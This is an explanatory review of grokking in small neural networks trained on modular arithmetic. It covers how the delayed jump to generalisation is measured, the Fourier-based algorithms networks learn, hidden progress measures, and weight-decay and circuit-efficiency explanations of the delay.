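# When small transformers suddenly learn modular arithmetic: timing, task difficulty and grokking

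## Modular arithmetic, small transformers and how a jump is timed

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early, stays near chance on all other examples for a long time, and then becomes almost perfect on those too within a short stretch of training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Grokking*, after they saw the pattern in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on tables of arithmetic. Much of the later research has also used such tables, because a researcher can list every possible question, knows every right answer, and can train hundreds of networks with little compute. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, call modular addition the fruit fly of the subject.

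### Arithmetic that wraps around

On a clock face, five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. Modular arithmetic works the same way with any number in place of twelve, called the modulus, p. With modulus 5, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 = 2, since 7 is 2 more than 5. Division undoes multiplication, so 3 ÷ 4 is the number that gives 3 when multiplied by 4. With modulus 5, that number is 2, because 4 × 2 = 8, which is 3 more than 5. When the modulus is prime, division by any number except zero has exactly one answer, which is one reason researchers favour primes such as 97 and 113.

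| a | a+0 | a+1 | a+2 | a+3 | a+4 | a÷1 | a÷2 | a÷3 | a÷4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The network's task is to fill in a table like this from some of its cells, which Power and colleagues liken to a Sudoku. For p = 97, the addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. The division table has no column for zero, so it has 97 × 96 = 9,312. The experimenter trains the network on a random share of the cells, called the training fraction. The remaining cells form the held-out set, which many papers call the test or validation set. These cells never influence the weights, so memorizing the training answers doesn't help the network fill them in. With 97 possible answers, random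 guessing is right about 1% of the time.

### What the network does with a question

The networks in most of these experiments start with no information about how numbers relate to each other. Each number is a single token, an arbitrary symbol with its own entry in a vocabulary. Nothing in the input shows that 46 comes after 45, or that 45 and 60 are both multiples of 15. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, write a question as four tokens: a, the operation sign, b and the equals sign. With modulus 97, the vocabulary then has 99 entries, one for each number and one for each sign. The network has to learn anything it represents about order, or about numbers lying on a circle, from the training examples.

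*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer whose design several later papers copied. This transformer is a good example, and it processes a question in four stages.

1. The embedding turns each token into a list of 128 numbers and adds a second list that encodes the token's position.
2. Attention carries information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. Four attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weighting of the positions.
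3. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the result. It has 512 units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative.
4. The unembedding converts the outcome into one score for each possible answer. The highest score is the network's answer, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

Power and colleagues used a transformer with two layers, each with attention and an MLP, and about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings. Some of the timing studies leave out attention and feed the two numbers straight into an MLP, a simpler network that also groks.

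### What happens during training

The weights start out random. Each training step computes the network's answers to a batch of training questions, measures how bad they are, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answers better.

The loss measures how poorly a network performs. In most of these experiments it is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a loss of about 4.6. One that gives the correct answer a probability of one in ten thousand has a loss of about 9.2. Accuracy is cruder, since it registers only whether the correct answer has the highest score. A network with 1% accuracy may be evenly unsure or confidently wrong, and the loss distinguishes these cases.

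The learning rate sets the size of the changes at each step. The optimiser is the rule that turns the measured directions, called gradients, into changes to the weights. Nearly all the studies here use AdamW, which divides a running average of each weight's recent gradients by a running estimate of their usual size. A weight with small but consistent gradients therefore still moves at a fair pace. This matters after memorisation, when the training loss is close to zero and the gradients are small.

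AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of the gradient. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) writes the learning rate as η and the weight decay as λ. Each step multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) before the optimiser adds its own change. At the most common settings, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, each weight loses a thousandth of its value per step and would halve in about 700 steps if nothing else changed it. A weight stays large only if gradient updates keep increasing its size. Researchers track the net effect with the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

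An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Some studies use the whole training set in every step ("full batch"), so one step is one epoch. Others use minibatches of, say, 512 questions, so an epoch takes several steps.

Two runs with the same settings still differ, because the initial weights, the cells in the training set and the order of the minibatches are chosen at random. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, and it can have a very large effect on timing. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 copies of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 that differed only in their seed. All 30 had memorised the training questions by step 250. One copy had not reached 95% held-out accuracy when training ended at step 25,000, and the other 29 reached it between steps 6,500 and 21,000. A single run from this setup is therefore a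 rather poor guide to when another will jump.

Even runs with the same seed can differ in whether they generalise. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer of about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10, once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads changes only the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding. This changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, though the total number of runs that generalised was similar (74 against 81). Earlier in the project, Ootani had seen three striking effects in single runs, including one in which using a graphics processor seemed to suppress grokking. All three disappeared when he compared many seeds.

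### The million-step run

The best-known picture of grokking comes from one run by Power and colleagues on division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so for about the first tenth of the run the network was putting more and more probability on wrong answers to problems it had not seen.

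This run was atypical. Power and colleagues trained it with plain Adam and no weight decay, and raised the limit to a million steps, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used AdamW with weight decay 1, a learning rate of 0.001 and a limit of 100,000 steps, with three seeds for each setting. Under that limit, the million-step run would have been recorded as never generalising. The delay also varies greatly with the operation and the training fraction, and with plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rise nearly together.

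For comparison, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, also with half the table but with weight decay 1. Over ten seeds, it reached 99% held-out accuracy after 1,840 steps on average, about 1,000 steps after it had memorised the training set. The headline run took more than 500 times as many steps, though weight decay may not account for the whole difference because the operation and depth also differ. Pearce and colleagues describe grokking as "a contingent phenomenon" that goes away when the model size, the weight decay or the amount of data is not right. A theory of the delay has to explain both the thousand-step and the million-step cases.

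### Putting a date on the jump

In a run with a held-out set, memorisation time is the first step or epoch at which training accuracy passes a threshold, nearly always 99%. Generalisation time is the first step or epoch at which held-out accuracy passes its own threshold. The delay is generalisation time minus memorisation time. Song and Ye count the delay as zero when the network generalises before it finishes memorising, which happens with their smaller models.

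Held-out accuracy climbs quickly but it does not climb instantly, so the choice of threshold moves the date. Take an invented run:

| Step | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 4% |
| 6,000 | 100% | 20% |
| 7,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
| 12,000 | 100% | 99% |

With a threshold of 50%, the jump comes at step 7,000 and the delay is 6,500 steps. At 90%, the jump comes at step 8,000 and the delay is 7,500 steps. At 99%, they are 12,000 and 11,500, because accuracy takes as long to rise from 90% to 99% as from 4% to 90%. The choice of threshold can also change which run counts as faster. A second run that crossed 50% at step 7,500 and 99% at step 9,000 would be slower than the first at the 50% threshold but faster at the 99% threshold.

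Real runs show the same spread. An MLP that Mehendale and Chopra trained on addition modulo 97 had an average held-out accuracy of 37% at step 10,000 and reached 95% only around step 12,600. Song and Ye use a threshold of 99% accuracy for memorisation but 98% for generalisation, because some of their runs hovered just above 98% for many epochs. A 99% threshold for generalisation would have given those runs a delay, and Song and Ye did not want to count them as grokking.

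The threshold also determines which runs count as grokked. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) completed 356 runs of up to 150,000 steps with different settings. He counted 297 as grokked at his chosen threshold of 95%, and would have counted 301 at 85% and 287 at 99%. This effect is mild, but it is stronger in Ootani's small transformer, where a run counts as grokked if its best held-out accuracy at any time reaches 70%. At one setting of weight decay, raising that threshold to 80% cuts the share of successful runs from 90% to 70%.

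Some experiments have no held-out set. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) generated fresh examples throughout training, so there was no fixed list to memorise and no delay to measure. Billa instead measures the acquisition step, the first step from which accuracy stays above a threshold. The threshold is 50%, and accuracy must stay above it for three successive checkpoints (points at which the network is saved and tested), so that a single chance result does not count. The acquisition step can be late and the rise in accuracy steep without any grokking, because grokking means that generalisation lags behind memorisation.

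The conventions vary even within one research group. In March 2026, Truong and colleagues used a 99% threshold for both times. In June, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) used a 90% threshold for generalisation.

| Study | Training threshold | Threshold for the jump | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | 99% | 99% | steps |
| Truong and colleagues, March | 99% | 99% | steps |
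| Song and Ye | 99% | 98% | epochs |
| Kataria | 99% | 95% | steps (full batch) |
| Mehendale and Chopra | 99% | 95% | steps (full batch) |
| Truong and colleagues, June | 99% | 90% | steps (full batch) |
| Ootani | none | 70%, best value in the run | epochs |
| Billa | none | 50% at three checkpoints in a row | steps |

The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely an event in training can be dated. Mehendale and Chopra tested their transformers every 250 steps in the runs they used for timing, so "memorised by step 250" means that memorisation happened at or before the first test. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that, so his late dates are much less precise than his early ones.

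The last column of the table causes more trouble than it seems to. The March runs of Truong and colleagues had about 4,700 training questions in minibatches of 512, or roughly nine steps to an epoch, so their average of 1,840 steps is only about 200 epochs. The transformers of Mehendale and Chopra trained on the full batch, where 6,500 to 21,000 steps are also 6,500 to 21,000 epochs. Counted in steps, these networks took between 3.5 and 11 times as long. Counted in epochs they took between 32 and 105 times as long. (They also had a smaller training fraction, 30% against 50%, so the comparison was never a clean one.)

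A fixed conversion rate between steps and epochs also doesn't help when the experiment varies the amount of data. Suppose the training fraction doubles, the minibatch size stays the same, and the network then needs half as many steps. Each epoch now contains twice as many steps, so the number of epochs falls to a quarter. Both figures are correct, but they suggest quite different laws for how data speeds up generalisation. Steps count weight updates, and so also how many times weight decay has been applied at a given setting, while epochs count how many times the network has been trained on each example.

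### Three explanations of the delay

Nanda and colleagues argue that a general algorithm for modular addition forms gradually inside the network during the long period when accuracy is flat, and that accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorised answers. Truong and colleagues explain the delay as the time weight decay takes to move the network from a memorising solution with large weights to a general one with small weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) traces a third explanation through several theoretical papers, in which the jump comes when the network switches to feature learning. The network first fits the training questions by recombining internal representations that have hardly changed since their random start, and only later changes the representations themselves.

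These accounts overlap, and Truong and colleagues suggested in their June paper that the forming algorithm may determine what the network learns while the weight norm determines when. The accounts disagree about what is happening while held-out accuracy is flat, whether anyone could measure it before the jump, and what causes what. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes two views of the cause. On one, the network generalises because its weight norm has fallen into a suitable range. On the other, the norm can fall without harming accuracy because the network has already found an efficient general solution. The accounts also give weight decay different roles. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their setup without some form of regularisation, the family of methods that includes weight decay. Yet the million-step run used no weight decay, and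 Boursier and colleagues list other cases in which the jump came without it.

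## The view that a general algorithm forms before accuracy shows it

The main evidence for hidden progress comes from Nanda and colleagues, who identified the algorithm that a trained transformer uses for modular addition. They found this algorithm already forming in copies of the network saved thousands of epochs before accuracy rose.

### Addition by rotation

The numbers 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with each number a at the angle 2πa/p. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum modulo p, because a full turn leads back to the start. With p = 7, each step is 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, or one full turn plus 51.4°. That is the position of 1, which is 3 + 5 modulo 7.

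The network represents each position by two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so it can't add the angles directly. The Fourier algorithm, as Nanda and colleagues describe it, solves this problem in four steps.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b. The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once, and with k = 2 they go round twice.
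2. Attention and the MLP multiply these values together and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Writing A and B for the two angles, the rules are cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. The output weights compare the result with the angle of every candidate answer c. Another identity of the same kind gives c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
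4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, step 1 gives the coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) for 3 and (−0.223, −0.975) for 5. In step 2, the new cosine is (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62, and the new sine comes to 0.78. These are the coordinates of 51.4°. Steps 3 and 4 then give these scores:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
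| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The right answer always scores 1 at each frequency, because a + b − c is then zero or a multiple of p. A single frequency gives it the highest score, but only by 0.38. Summing the scores from all three frequencies increases the lead to 3.5.

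At p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the best wrong one. The right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a lead of about 0.0015. Changing the frequency doesn't help, because with a prime modulus every frequency gives some wrong answer that same score. At frequency 14, the answer that is off by 8 gets it, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113. Frequency 35 gives that answer a score of −0.99, so adding the two waves rules it out. However, both waves give a high score to the answer that is off by 16, and a third frequency, such as 52, is needed to lower it. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five give the right answer a score of 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

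The size of the lead matters because the network's probabilities depend exponentially on differences in score. To make the right answer a hundred times as likely as the runner-up, the network would have to multiply a single wave by about 3,000, but the five waves by only about 2. Large multipliers need large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

### The evidence that the network works this way

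Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible questions as training data. They used full-batch training and AdamW with weight decay 1, with a limit of 40,000 epochs. They analysed one run in detail and checked the result on four more seeds.

If the network places numbers on circles, its embedding should consist of a few waves. A Fourier transform splits any list of values into waves of different frequencies, and 56 frequencies are possible here. Only six were noticeably present in the embedding, and the later layers used five. A sum of five waves of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) also accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores, which form a 113 × 113 × 113 table.

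Step 2 is hard for a network because most of its layers take weighted sums and don't multiply one input by another. Attention can, because it multiplies the information it carries by a weighting that depends on a and b. In the main run, two of the four attention heads multiplied waves in this way, each at one frequency, while the other two mostly made the embeddings larger. Of the 512 units in the MLP, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

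All of this could in principle be a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which delete or replace part of a network to see whether its answers get worse.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Delete the ten directions (a cosine and a sine per frequency) that feed the scores | 5.27 |

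Without the five frequencies, the network does worse than an even guess over the 113 answers, which has a loss of 4.73. It does better than the full network when only those frequencies are kept. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because it shows that the network relies on these frequencies to get the right answers and that the remainder slightly worsens its performance.

The networks trained from the other four seeds used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. Every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised also used this algorithm, including two-layer transformers and networks for p = 53 and p = 109. The algorithm was a looser match for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Some of those used eight or nine frequencies, and the waves accounted for little more than 70% of the variance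 in their scores.

### Looking back through the run

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could test for them at any earlier point in training, and they defined two progress measures to do so. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the network's scores. It falls when the general algorithm becomes usable. The excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when the five frequencies are deleted. While the network relies on memorised answers, the deletion hardly matters, because those answers are spread over all frequencies. The excluded loss rises when the network comes to rely on the Fourier algorithm.

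| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular algorithm. For 8,000 epochs the ordinary curves were flat while the network shifted from memorising the answers to its training questions to calculating them. The training loss could stay flat because both methods give the right answer on those questions. On held-out questions, the memorised part adds large and essentially arbitrary scores, which outweigh those from the wave-based calculation until weight decay has removed them. During this period, accuracy with only the five frequencies kept was well above the network's real accuracy, which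 fits the idea that leftover memorisation was hiding a usable circuit.

The phases partly overlap. The restricted loss curve bends when held-out loss begins to drop, so something in the algorithm itself speeds up then. The weights also become concentrated on a few frequencies only slowly during circuit formation, then sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms well before grokking occurs. Their curves support the slightly weaker claim that it is far advanced by then but still improving.

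Nanda and colleagues also speculate about why the circuit's growth would speed up in their networks. Each part of a circuit is useful only if the others work. A good embedding helps little if the output weights can't use it, so at the start there is little gradient to improve either one. As one part improves, the gradient on the others grows, and the whole circuit improves faster. This acceleration has been proved for a simpler problem.

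### Hidden growth on a flat curve: sparse parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of n random values, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of these values, and the learner isn't given their positions. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. A guess with two of the three positions right has zero correlation with the label, the same as a guess with none right.

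A wide range of networks solved it anyway. Barak and colleagues tried n = 10, 20 and 30 with k = 2, 3 and 4, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 and fifteen combinations of network type and size. In every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. In almost all the training curves, error stayed flat for a long stretch and then fell rapidly.

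Three observations count against blind search, the obvious explanation for such a curve, in which the network wanders until it happens on the right set. Blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but no run did in a million trials. Runs that started from the same weights but received different data finished at about the same time, so the timing depended more on the starting weights than on luck during training. Under blind search, wider networks should also find the answer sooner, as more people searching a field would, but extra width didn't help beyond a certain point.

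Barak and colleagues found a faint but steady signal in the gradient. In the simplest case they analysed, the average gradient is larger on the k relevant inputs than on the rest, by an amount proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2). They call this difference the Fourier gap. Individual examples are too noisy to reveal it, but averaging over m examples reduces the noise in proportion to 1/√m, so the signal emerges once m reaches roughly n^(k−1). Doubling n therefore requires about four times as many examples when k = 3 and about eight times as many when k = 4. At a fixed batch size, more examples take more steps, so training time grows roughly as n to a power set by k. The measured times followed such a rule for small n but grew faster for larger n, perhaps because the weights drift during training and change the gradient.

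The analysis also gives the shape of the curve. Barak and colleagues constructed an idealised network that divides the inputs into k groups with one relevant input in each, takes a weighted sum within every group, and multiplies the sums. The weight on each relevant input then grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other groups. If k = 3 and all the weights start at 1, the relevant weight v obeys dv/dt = v², and the solution is v = 1/(1 − t). For three groups of 10,000 inputs, their equations give the following:

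| Share of training time gone | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.0% |
| 97% | 33 | 51% |
| 99% | 100 | 66% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 93% |
| 99.8% | 500 | 100% |

Accuracy stays near the 50% expected from guessing for 97% of the run, while the relevant weight grows more than thirtyfold, smoothly and at an increasing rate. This growth has no visible effect on accuracy because the 9,999 irrelevant weights in each group together contribute noise about a hundred times as large as one starting weight. The signal has to approach that level before it changes many answers.

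Most of these parity runs used fresh examples at every step, so their late jumps are not grokking in the strict sense. Barak and colleagues did get grokking in the same task with a fixed training set of moderate size. In both their result and that of Nanda and colleagues, a useful component grows early while something larger masks it. Noise from the irrelevant inputs masks it in parity with fresh data, and the memorised answers mask it in modular addition.

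### Which algorithm is it?

Later research has largely confirmed that networks add with waves, while revising how they combine them and when the waves appear.

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) gave formulas for weights that solve the task without any training. His network has two layers and no attention, and its hidden units square their input. The square of cos A + cos B contains the term cos(A + B), so squaring can replace the multiplication in step 2. It also produces unwanted waves, such as cos(A − B) and cos 2A. Gromov's solution shifts the waves so that the wanted terms from all the units line up and the unwanted ones cancel. In each unit the weights are cos(2πka/p + φ₁) for the first number, cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) for the second and cos(2πkc/p + φ₃) for the answer. The shifts φ₁ and φ₂ are random, and φ₃ is their sum. The unwanted terms cancel only approximately, but they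 cancel better as the network gets wider.

Ordinary training produced nearly the same weights. In Gromov's trained networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. This independently supports the algorithm, since the evidence came from a formula and a different type of network. However, the timing fits less well with the view that the algorithm forms before accuracy shows it. Gromov reports that the periodic structure was absent while the network was overfitting and formed during the same stretch of training as the jump in accuracy. His networks also grokked with no weight decay or other regularisation. A long period of hidden circuit formation may therefore occur only in some training setups.

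He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, argue that the algorithm begins to form earlier than Nanda and colleagues did. They trained two-layer networks of 512 units on addition modulo 23. Each unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. All the frequencies grow during training, and each grows faster the larger it already is and the better its input and output waves line up. Small initial differences therefore widen until each unit has a single frequency. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each frequency has its ticket before training begins. They proved the result for units that square their input and start with small weights.

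To study grokking, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the table with weight decay 2. The network had memorised its training questions by about step 1,000. It was already more than a lookup table, because it also answered held-out questions correctly when the training set contained the same two numbers in the opposite order. It failed on pairs that were missing from the training set in both orders. They describe the memorising network as a perturbed version of the Fourier solution, with too many frequencies still active in each unit. Up to about step 10,000, the leading frequency in each unit kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and test loss fell sharply. After that, weight decay slowly brought accuracy up to 100%.

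Nanda and colleagues describe two solutions side by side, one of which replaces the other, whereas He and colleagues describe the general solution emerging from the memorising one as excess waves are removed. The accounts may differ because the first study used a transformer with p = 113, while the second used a simpler network with p = 23 and trained it on far more of the table.

Networks can also combine the waves in more than one way. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some transformers use a method they named the pizza, rather than the clock that Nanda and colleagues had described. Both methods place a and b on a circle, but the clock computes the angle of the sum, while the pizza takes the midpoint between the two positions.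 Seen from the centre, the midpoint lies at half the summed angle (or exactly opposite), so later layers can recover the sum from it. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where the direction is hard to read. A pair that is opposite at one frequency is usually not opposite at another, which is another reason to use several frequencies. Training settings affect which method a network learns, and some networks contain both.

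McCracken and colleagues argue that these are variants of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to split a calculation into smaller ones. A number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify it modulo 91. If they are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because no other number below 91 has both remainders. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number below 91.

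A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, but a wave can still group numbers loosely. As explained above, a unit at frequency 14 responds almost equally to numbers that are 8 apart. It therefore picks out the right answer and the answers 8 or 16 away on either side, with a gradually weaker response at larger multiples of 8. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. A second frequency picks out a different group, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. They call this scheme the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

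The scheme makes a prediction about numbers. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a modulus of 113 needs six frequencies, and a modulus ten times as large needs only eight. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks had one to four layers, with and without attention, and the moduli included primes, powers of two and other composite numbers. With a modulus of 66, which does have factors, the networks favoured frequencies that divide it, as the scheme would suggest.

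Simple one-layer networks without a trainable embedding depart from the logarithmic rule and use every available frequency, which is about half the modulus in number. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding cuts the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. A follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), further narrows the difference between the clock and pizza methods. It argues that if every unit follows a single wave, the first layer always represents the two inputs either as a torus, which keeps both angles separate, or as the disk of the pizza method.

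The common scheme convincingly describes finished networks, though it applies widely partly because it is so general. It does not specify how the network multiplies, how many units the network uses for each frequency, or how quickly any of this forms.

### Were the measures built with hindsight?

Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies to keep by examining the finished network, so nobody could have calculated their restricted loss at epoch 5,000 of a first run. A sceptic can also say that anyone who searches old checkpoints for pieces of the final solution is bound to find some.

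This objection is less serious for the historical claim, because a researcher has to know the final algorithm to ask how much of it was present at epoch 5,000. The excluded loss also shows more than the presence of some pieces, since it rises only if the network has come to depend on those frequencies for its answers. The objection is serious for use as a warning, though there are some partial replies. Nanda and colleagues mention a version of the excluded loss that deletes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest effect, and its curves looked much the same. A researcher using this version doesn't need to know the winning frequencies in advance, but still needs to know that frequencies are what matter. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies both measures to a different task, a checkerboard pattern on a 48 × 48 grid, but the calculation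 there also starts from the correct rule.

Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, which requires no knowledge of the relevant inputs. While the loss was still flat, this change grew visibly faster than random drift would. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that need no analysis of the task and reports that they reveal hidden progress in parity, modular addition and related problems. These measures are harder to interpret, because a rise in them isn't enough to identify which algorithm is forming.

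An early signal may be unrelated to generalisation. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) counts how many hidden units share the same strongest frequency when the answers are in their natural mathematical order. This count rises before accuracy does, and earlier than the same count for randomly ordered answers, so it does reflect structure in the task. But its early rise did not distinguish it from memorisation, which also comes before the jump in accuracy, and the time at which the units came to agree was only weakly related to the time of grokking. Rising before accuracy is therefore weak evidence for any progress measure. Nanda and colleagues have a stronger case because they also used ablations, which show what the measured component does.

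### From a mechanism to a timescale

Knowing what grows during the flat period isn't enough to explain why the period lasts 8,000 epochs rather than 800. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen. Their five runs, which used different random seeds, had all finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each.

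An account of this type can give a timescale for sparse parity, because the strength of the signal is known and determines how training time grows with n and k. He and colleagues make partial progress towards a timescale for modular addition. In their networks, the initial size and alignment of each wave determine how fast it grows, which could explain why results differ between seeds. However, their theory covers simplified networks early in training and does not give the length of the delay in a transformer.

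When Nanda and colleagues trained the same transformer without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general algorithm did not form at all. In that setup, weight decay was therefore needed from the beginning for the circuit to form, as well as for clearing away the memorised answers at the end. The strength of weight decay may also affect how fast the circuit grows before accuracy improves.

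## The view that weight decay sets the length of the delay

The second explanation is that the network generalises once weight decay has shrunk the large weights of its memorising solution. This leads to a formula for the delay, which researchers can compare with measured times.

### Why a general solution needs smaller weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained small networks at many different fixed weight norms. Plotted against the norm, training loss was L-shaped: high where the weights were too small to fit the data, and close to zero at every larger norm. Test loss was U-shaped and lowest in a middle band of norms. Above that band, a network can fit every training question and still fail on new ones. Its training loss is then so low that almost no gradient remains, and weight decay is the main thing still moving the network's weight norm towards the band.

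In Liu and colleagues' transformer runs on addition modulo 113, the weight norm rose during memorisation, peaked while the network was overfitting, and fell below its starting value by the time the network generalised. When they fixed the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together. They also created a delay where there normally isn't one, in a network for recognising handwritten digits, by giving it unusually large starting weights and cutting its training set from 60,000 images to 1,000.

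In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose a reason why general solutions have smaller weights. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the scores it produces for a given weight norm. A network that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its cross-entropy by making its scores larger, but this requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises in proportion to the square of the norm. If a memorising circuit needs a norm of 20 to produce the same scores as a general circuit with a norm of 10, its penalty is four times as large. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

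For this to produce a delay, the network must also learn the general circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two lookup tables. The general table gave the right answer to every question, while the other was right on the training questions but confidently wrong elsewhere. Training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. When the general table was more efficient but took longer to learn, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables took equally long to learn, there was no delay.

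A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to store every additional example, while a general circuit's efficiency stays the same because it already answers the new examples correctly. Varma and colleagues infer that there is a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and that memorising is more efficient below it.

From this they predicted two behaviours they had not seen in earlier work. In "ungrokking", a network that has already generalised should return to memorising if it continues training on far fewer examples than the critical number. In "semi-grokking", a network trained on roughly the critical number should end up with a mixture of both circuits, so its accuracy should rise late and only to a middling level. They produced both behaviours in practice. A network that had grokked fell back to poor test performance on a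 smaller training set, and another rose late to 83% accuracy.

Ungrokking is good evidence for the role of efficiency. The network already had a general solution that answered all the remaining training questions, so slow formation of that solution can't explain why it went back to memorising. However, these tests show which solution training ends with, not how long it takes to get there. The critical dataset size should be the same at every strength of weight decay, since it depends only on which circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues accept that stronger weight decay may make grokking happen sooner, but their theory doesn't predict when it will happen.

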